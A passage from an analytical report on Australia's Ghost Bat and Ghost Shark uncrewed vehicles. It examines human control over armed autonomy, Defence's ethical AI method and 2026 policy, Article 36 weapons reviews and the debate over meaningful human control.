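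The ministerial statement does not say who would authorise any of this. Neither did Conroy, Hammond or Goodrich at the factory opening a year earlier, although Conroy called strike "a critical part" of Ghost Shark's capability. Journalists at that press conference asked about exports, production and security, but not about who would approve an attack. Ghost Fleet's *Ghost Shark and the Undersea Autonomy Race* calls the vehicle's command-and-control arrangements "opaque", which fairly describes the public record.

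The Navy may have strict rules that it keeps secret, so the silence does not show that Ghost Shark could attack without approval. Ghost Bat's programme also has secrets, but its officials and manufacturer have still said who approved each weapon in its trials.

### A submarine out of contact

Human control is hardest to maintain over an armed submarine that nobody can contact. The Navy's rules for Ghost Shark are not public, so the analysis below covers the general problem.

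Supervision is much easier in the air than underwater. Radio signals reach an aircraft almost instantly, and in June 2026 Boeing announced links that would let Ghost Bat's custodian work from "unlimited standoff distances". Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, and the very low frequencies that reach deeper carry little information. Sound travels well underwater, but at only about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a message takes 100 seconds to reach a vehicle 150 kilometres away. Sound also carries much less data than ordinary radio, and an adversary may hear it. A submarine can come near the surface to communicate, but that makes it easier to find.

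Aircraft can also lose contact if equipment fails or an adversary jams the signal, and none of the public accounts explains what Ghost Bat would do then. Losing contact is a fault for an aircraft with a human custodian, but it may be a normal part of the mission for a stealthy submarine such as Ghost Shark.

Suppose an uncrewed submarine leaves port with orders to lay mines three weeks later, and the two sides agree to a ceasefire in the second week. Its commanders can call it back if they can reach it. Otherwise, whether it lays the mines depends on the instructions it left with.

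Those instructions could forbid the submarine from using any weapon until it had made contact and a person had approved. This would keep a human in the loop but somewhat reduce stealth and speed. In the ceasefire example, the submarine would request permission and its commanders would refuse.

Commanders could instead choose a particular place or target before departure and let the submarine carry out the attack alone. They could add limits, such as an expiry date for the order. A person would still have selected the target, but nobody could check whether the reasons for attacking it still held. The submarine would attack despite the ceasefire unless the order had already expired.

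Commanders could also describe a type of target and let the submarine look for one. The software would then decide whether a particular ship matched the description. The submarine would be selecting and attacking a target without a person approving that target, even though a person had approved the mission.

The last two arrangements would both count as autonomous on the Army's scale, because a human starts the process and the system then acts independently. But they leave very different decisions to the software. The statement "a human made the decision" would be true of both, so it is uninformative unless it also specifies what the human decided and when. Defence's 2026 policy uses the term "control model" for how a person exercises control while a system operates.

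An uncrewed submarine could spend weeks out of contact, acting on old orders with nobody on board to reconsider them. Crewed submarines also act on old orders during long periods out of contact, but their captains can notice that circumstances have changed. A missile may also fly without supervision, but usually only for minutes.

The Human Rights Commission told Parliament that a lethal technology should be prohibited if it cannot work with an informed human in the loop, or if it is designed to operate without human oversight. A submarine could meet that standard if it needed human approval for every attack, but not if it attacked while out of contact. Australia has not joined the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Army website.

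Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, quotes Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales who is sceptical of relying on a human in the loop. Baker argues that this requires a reliable communications link, and that anyone who has one "might just as well" use a remotely piloted system. The Ghost Bat trials count against his second point, because autonomy let one person direct several aircraft even though the operators had a link. His first point applies to a submarine out of contact, where nobody can approve an attack as it happens.

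Baker thinks the commander or operator should decide what is ethically acceptable, and that the question is whether the weapon can follow that decision. This gives human control a workable meaning before the submarine departs, but it is demanding. The commander must foresee the situations the submarine might meet, and the submarine must detect when its orders do not cover the situation it is in.

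Glen Schafer, a former head of the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, told Powell that systems could record every data point and decision, so that people could check afterwards whether an attack had complied with the law. But any records still on board would be lost if the vehicle never came back, and Anduril says that Ghost Shark can be "attritable" in wartime, meaning that its owners can accept losing some of the vehicles.

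## How ethical AI commitments were said to apply

Some of Defence's ethical commitments on AI bind it much more tightly than others. A research method is only advice unless a contract or an order requires a project team to follow it. A policy binds Defence's own staff, but Defence can rewrite it. A legal duty, such as the Article 36 review of new weapons, binds Australia as a state, whatever Defence's policy is. A public assurance that a weapon will be used ethically mainly puts the speaker's reputation at risk.

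### The Method

In February 2021 DSTG released a technical report by Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, usually shortened to the Method. It came out of a three-day workshop that DSTG ran in Canberra in 2019 with the Air Force's Plan Jericho programme and the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre. The workshop drew 104 people from 45 organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross and two organisations connected with Ghost Bat, Boeing's advanced research division and BAE Systems. Anduril is not on the list of attendees.

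Only 56 participants used the online platform to propose "hypotheses" about ethical AI, attach evidence and vote on each other's ideas, and Devitt and colleagues call the resulting data patchy. They kept the hypotheses with the most evidence and agreement, consulted people in Defence and arrived at 20 topics. They grouped the topics under five "facets" of ethical AI: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Each facet has a question, such as "How is AI controlled?"

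The organisers chose not to give command its own discussion table because it overlapped with the other subjects. They admitted that this was controversial, since there was significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other military function. Command was still one of the 20 topics, but the workshop spent less time than it might have on the people who order attacks.

The Method includes three practical tools. Developers use a checklist to describe where the military will use the system, which decisions it will support and how it will work with its operators. A risk matrix lists each ethical risk with the action needed, a deadline and the person responsible. For larger projects with serious ethical risks, the contractor would write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which would also help Defence prepare its Article 36 review.

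The Method was not binding. Its cover states that it does not represent "an official position of Defence", and its template for the contractor's ethics plan carries a similar warning. A contractor would have to produce a plan only if Defence required one in a contract. The first Ghost Shark contract was an obvious candidate for that requirement, because DSTG signed it fifteen months after releasing the Method. Public accounts of the contract describe the money, the prototypes and the committees but mention no ethics plan.

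### Where researchers applied it

When DSTG released the Method, Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then the Air Force's head of capability, connected it with Ghost Bat. She said that applying the tools to "projects such as the Loyal Wingman" would help Defence explore autonomy, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2021). She did not say that anyone had started applying them. The aircraft first flew eleven days after the release, so the Method came too late to influence the original airframe but could still influence the autonomy.

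DSTG's own case study applied the Method to a different system, an imagined command system modelled on Allied IMPACT. Allied IMPACT is research software from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States that let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes the work as the first formal application of the Method.

The case study took one full-time worker about three months. Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence develop a framework for deciding when operators and commanders are accountable for decisions made by or with AI, review their training and adopt a policy on data for AI. They acknowledged that Defence might already have relevant policies, which they had not had time to examine thoroughly.

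Some of their questions apply equally to a person directing several Ghost Bats. If the software offers an operator three courses of action and the operator picks the best, is the operator to blame if a fourth would have avoided harm? Future software might also hide information from an operator who seems overloaded. That could help the operator concentrate, but the information might be vital.

The other case study is of a real product. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a paper with the same main title as DSTG's report, describes Athena AI, which warns operators when a person or object is protected from attack. It looks for signs of surrender or injury, for example, and for symbols such as the red cross. Its developers worked with lawyers and ethicists to write a 70-page legal and ethical framework, and revisited their risk matrix at every project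 milestone.

The Athena AI case shows that a company can use the Method's tools, but it is weak evidence that the tools work. Some of them came from the Athena project. Two of the people who wrote the paper had also written the Method, and another worked for Athena AI. Much of the testing had not yet been done.

Neither case study covers Ghost Bat or Ghost Shark, and no application of the Method to either vehicle is publicly known. Defence may have applied it and kept the results private, since a serious list of a weapon's ethical risks would also reveal its weaknesses.

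An undated Royal Australian Air Force web page describes Ghost Bat as a way to investigate levels of autonomy, uses of AI and forms of human-machine teaming "that will ensure Australia's legal and ethical obligations are met". The page presents the aircraft as a means of finding out how to meet those obligations, which is a reasonable purpose for a test aircraft. It does not show that Defence has worked out how to meet them, and it does not mention the Method or any other standard for judging success.

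### The 2026 policy

For most of the development of both vehicles, Defence seems to have had no binding ethics policy specifically for AI. In *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, Devitt and Copeland (2022) reported that Australia had not adopted one for Defence as of late 2021. The government's general policy on AI, which took effect in September 2024, excluded the defence portfolio.

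In March 2026 Defence published the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which carries the previous year's copyright date. It covers AI from research to decommissioning, so it applies to DSTG's scientists as well as to the Navy and the Air Force. It requires Defence to use AI lawfully, control its risks in proportion to their likely consequences and follow five principles:

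- Accountable: staff must use informed judgement, and an identifiable Defence official must answer for every outcome.
- Bias and harm mitigation: designs must allow people to detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they could reasonably anticipate.
- Explainable: people must be able to trace how the system's inputs relate to its outputs.
- Human-centric: Defence must consider the system's likely and potential effects on people.
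- Reliable and secure: the system must perform dependably in well-defined uses, resist interference and have provisions for failure.

The main mechanism for enforcing this is the Accountable Officer, the official answerable for an AI capability at its current stage in the life cycle. When a vehicle moves from acquisition into service, for example, the outgoing officer must document the system's risks and limitations, accept them and explain them to the successor before handing over. Accountable Officers can delegate tasks but remain accountable for the results, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

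Suppose a Ghost Shark in Navy service laid a mine in the wrong place because of a fault in software that DSTG had written years earlier. The current Accountable Officer would answer for the outcome, and the DSTG staff involved would still be accountable for their own contributions. If Anduril had written the software, Defence would have to hold the company to account through the contract, because Anduril's engineers are not Defence officials. The policy has no specific rule for work finished before it existed.

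This partly fills the gap that Gaetjens and colleagues identified. Defence now has a rule for finding an accountable official, but the policy does not specify how well an operator must understand a recommendation before it is fair to blame them for approving it. It requires only that users receive training and support in proportion to the risk.

The policy also requires staff working on AI in a weapon system to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" on whether and when they need an Article 36 review. Roberson and colleagues had complained that these reviews typically came late in the acquisition process, when it is harder to change a design. Early advice should help, although the lawyers could still advise holding the review later.

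The policy gives the Accountable Officer the most discretion over human control. The officer must ensure that each system has an appropriate control model. Examples include keeping a human in or on the loop, teams of humans and machines, and teams of machines. The policy does not rank these models or reserve any decision for a person. An officer could apparently choose a model in which a submarine selects and attacks a target while out of contact, provided that this was lawful and the officer had documented and accepted the risks. The policy does not require Defence to publish the choice.

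### The Method's questions and the two vehicles

The Method's five questions are a useful test of the public record, even if nobody in Defence has formally put them to either vehicle.

| Question | Ghost Bat | Ghost Shark | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility: who is responsible for AI? | An operator authorised the weapon release in each of the two reported trials | The Navy operates it; nobody has said who would authorise an attack | The Accountable Officers; how operators, commanders and makers share responsibility |
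| Governance: how is AI controlled? | A person is "always" in control, from the ground or another aircraft | Anduril's Lattice software provides command and control | The control models; what each vehicle does if it loses contact |
| Trust: how can AI be trusted? | More than 100 flights by November 2025, then missile and bombing trials | Three prototypes and some exercises, with few published results | Failure rates; performance under jamming or with a wrong target |
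| Law: how can AI be used lawfully? | A general promise to review all weapons under Article 36 | The same general promise | Whether any review has taken place, its result and any conditions |
| Traceability: how are the actions of AI recorded? | No specific answer | No specific answer | What the vehicle records, who can inspect it and whether the record would survive a loss |

Ghost Bat does better on responsibility and governance. DSTG's contribution of "trusted autonomy" skills to Ghost Shark is relevant to trust, but without test results it doesn't show whether the system can be trusted.

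The lack of any answer on traceability is the most serious gap for accountability. Without records, an Accountable Officer can accept blame for a bad attack but can't establish whether the operator, the software or a faulty sensor caused it. Devitt and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision after a bad outcome. Defence can do this privately if it keeps good records, so it could satisfy the Method on traceability and still tell the public very little.

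### The dispute over Article 36 reviews

The government promised in its 2024 investment programme, which names both vehicles, that every weapon Defence acquires will undergo an Article 36 review before use. Neither Defence nor the manufacturers appear to have announced a completed review for Ghost Bat, Ghost Shark or their payloads.

The Australian Human Rights Commission objected to this secrecy at the first of two parliamentary inquiries. It called the reviews a critical safeguard but said they lack "both transparency and accountability", according to the Parliament of Australia. It added that no mechanism ensures compliance if a state fails to do a review.

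The Commission also argued that AI could arguably never apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. In its view, a machine cannot weigh human lives because it does not understand their value. This objection is weak for the Ghost Bat trials, where a person approved each weapon release, but it would be much stronger for a Ghost Shark that attacked while out of contact.

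Defence told the inquiry that existing law covers autonomous weapons. It said it reviews new and materially modified weapons before acquiring and using them, and will not deploy one that it cannot use lawfully. It also relies on a layered "system of controls". Devitt and Copeland list its nine stages, as Australia described them internationally in 2019. They run from the legal framework and design, through testing, training and limits on use, to evaluation after the action.

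The layers respond well to the worry that everything depends on one legal review, but they do little to address the Commission's complaint about transparency, because Defence runs most of them and outsiders can't see whether they work. Although publishing a full review could expose a weapon's limitations, Defence could at least confirm that a review had taken place without revealing much.

Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the inquiry that the existing rules could in principle deal with new technologies, though many might need reinterpreting. He accepted that autonomy could make it hard to find an individual with the intent that criminal law requires. In that case, he said, the state that chose to use the system would be responsible. Liivoja had co-led the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre's work on law and ethics, so he knew the subject well but was not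 entirely independent of Defence. However, the research group he helped lead called Defence's AI policy "confused and convoluted".

Liivoja and the Commission can both be right, because the law may be adequate even if the public has no means of checking that Defence follows it. State responsibility means that Australia must answer for a breach, which is different from a person facing punishment. Defence now has a named official, the Accountable Officer, but being accountable under a policy does not make that person guilty of a crime.

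Software updates make the reviews harder still. Anduril plans to keep improving Ghost Shark's autonomy. If it changes how the submarine recognises ships after Defence has reviewed it, somebody must decide whether the change is large enough to require another review. According to the Parliament of Australia's report on the second inquiry, RAND told the inquiry that the military had revised its guide to legal reviews and added a "functional review" for technologies such as autonomous systems and AI. This may address the problem, but the report does not explain how the new review works or what would trigger it.

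Parliament has mostly sided with Defence. At the first inquiry, the committee accepted that existing law, particularly Article 36, could regulate AI in weapons, and that state responsibility would apply where no individual was responsible. An earlier Senate committee was more doubtful and recommended in 2015 that Australia support international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, as Devitt and Copeland note.

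The second inquiry's committee acknowledged receiving "limited evidence" of how Defence ensures that it complies with international policy, but was "satisfied" that the military was meeting international and domestic requirements. The chapter cites Defence's commitments and its revised review process, but no completed review of either vehicle. The committee's satisfaction is therefore better evidence of its trust in Defence than of Defence's compliance. The committee also recommended that the government ensure that regulations on Defence's use of autonomous systems are fit for purpose.

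### Meaningful human control

Many states and experts want a firmer rule, usually called "meaningful human control". RAND told the first inquiry that almost everyone internationally agrees that decisions to end human life should remain under such control, although states disagree about what it requires. Australia has argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would be premature, and unnecessary for now if states uphold existing law. It also did not join the 2025 call for meaningful human control.

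Defence has preferred to let the point of human control vary. Devitt and colleagues quote General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, as saying in 2019 that human discretion was important at some point but "that point of interface will vary". The 2026 policy takes much the same approach by putting "human judgement and accountability" at the centre of responsible AI, which guarantees that a person will answer for an attack even if no one approved it.

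Critics soon complained that the policy was too vague. An article in The Cove calls it "the right policy" but agrees with a March 2026 analysis in The Conversation that it lacks detail on implementation. For example, the policy lists testing as a control measure but does not explain how Defence should test AI in weapons. The Cove article describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to make a decision and must invent a procedure because nobody has written one.

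The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* supports the military's adoption of AI but urges the government to publicly rule out automating certain decisions. It points out that even the United States and China have affirmed that humans will make the final decisions about nuclear weapons.

The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) criticises the policy from the opposite direction, warning that it could hold back electronic warfare, which includes detecting and disrupting the radio links that control enemy drones. Electronic attacks can happen too quickly for a person to approve each response, so a rule requiring approval for everything would be dangerous. But this is a weak argument against having any minimum standard, because Defence could require a person to approve every attack on a crewed ship and still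 let software jam a drone's radio signal.
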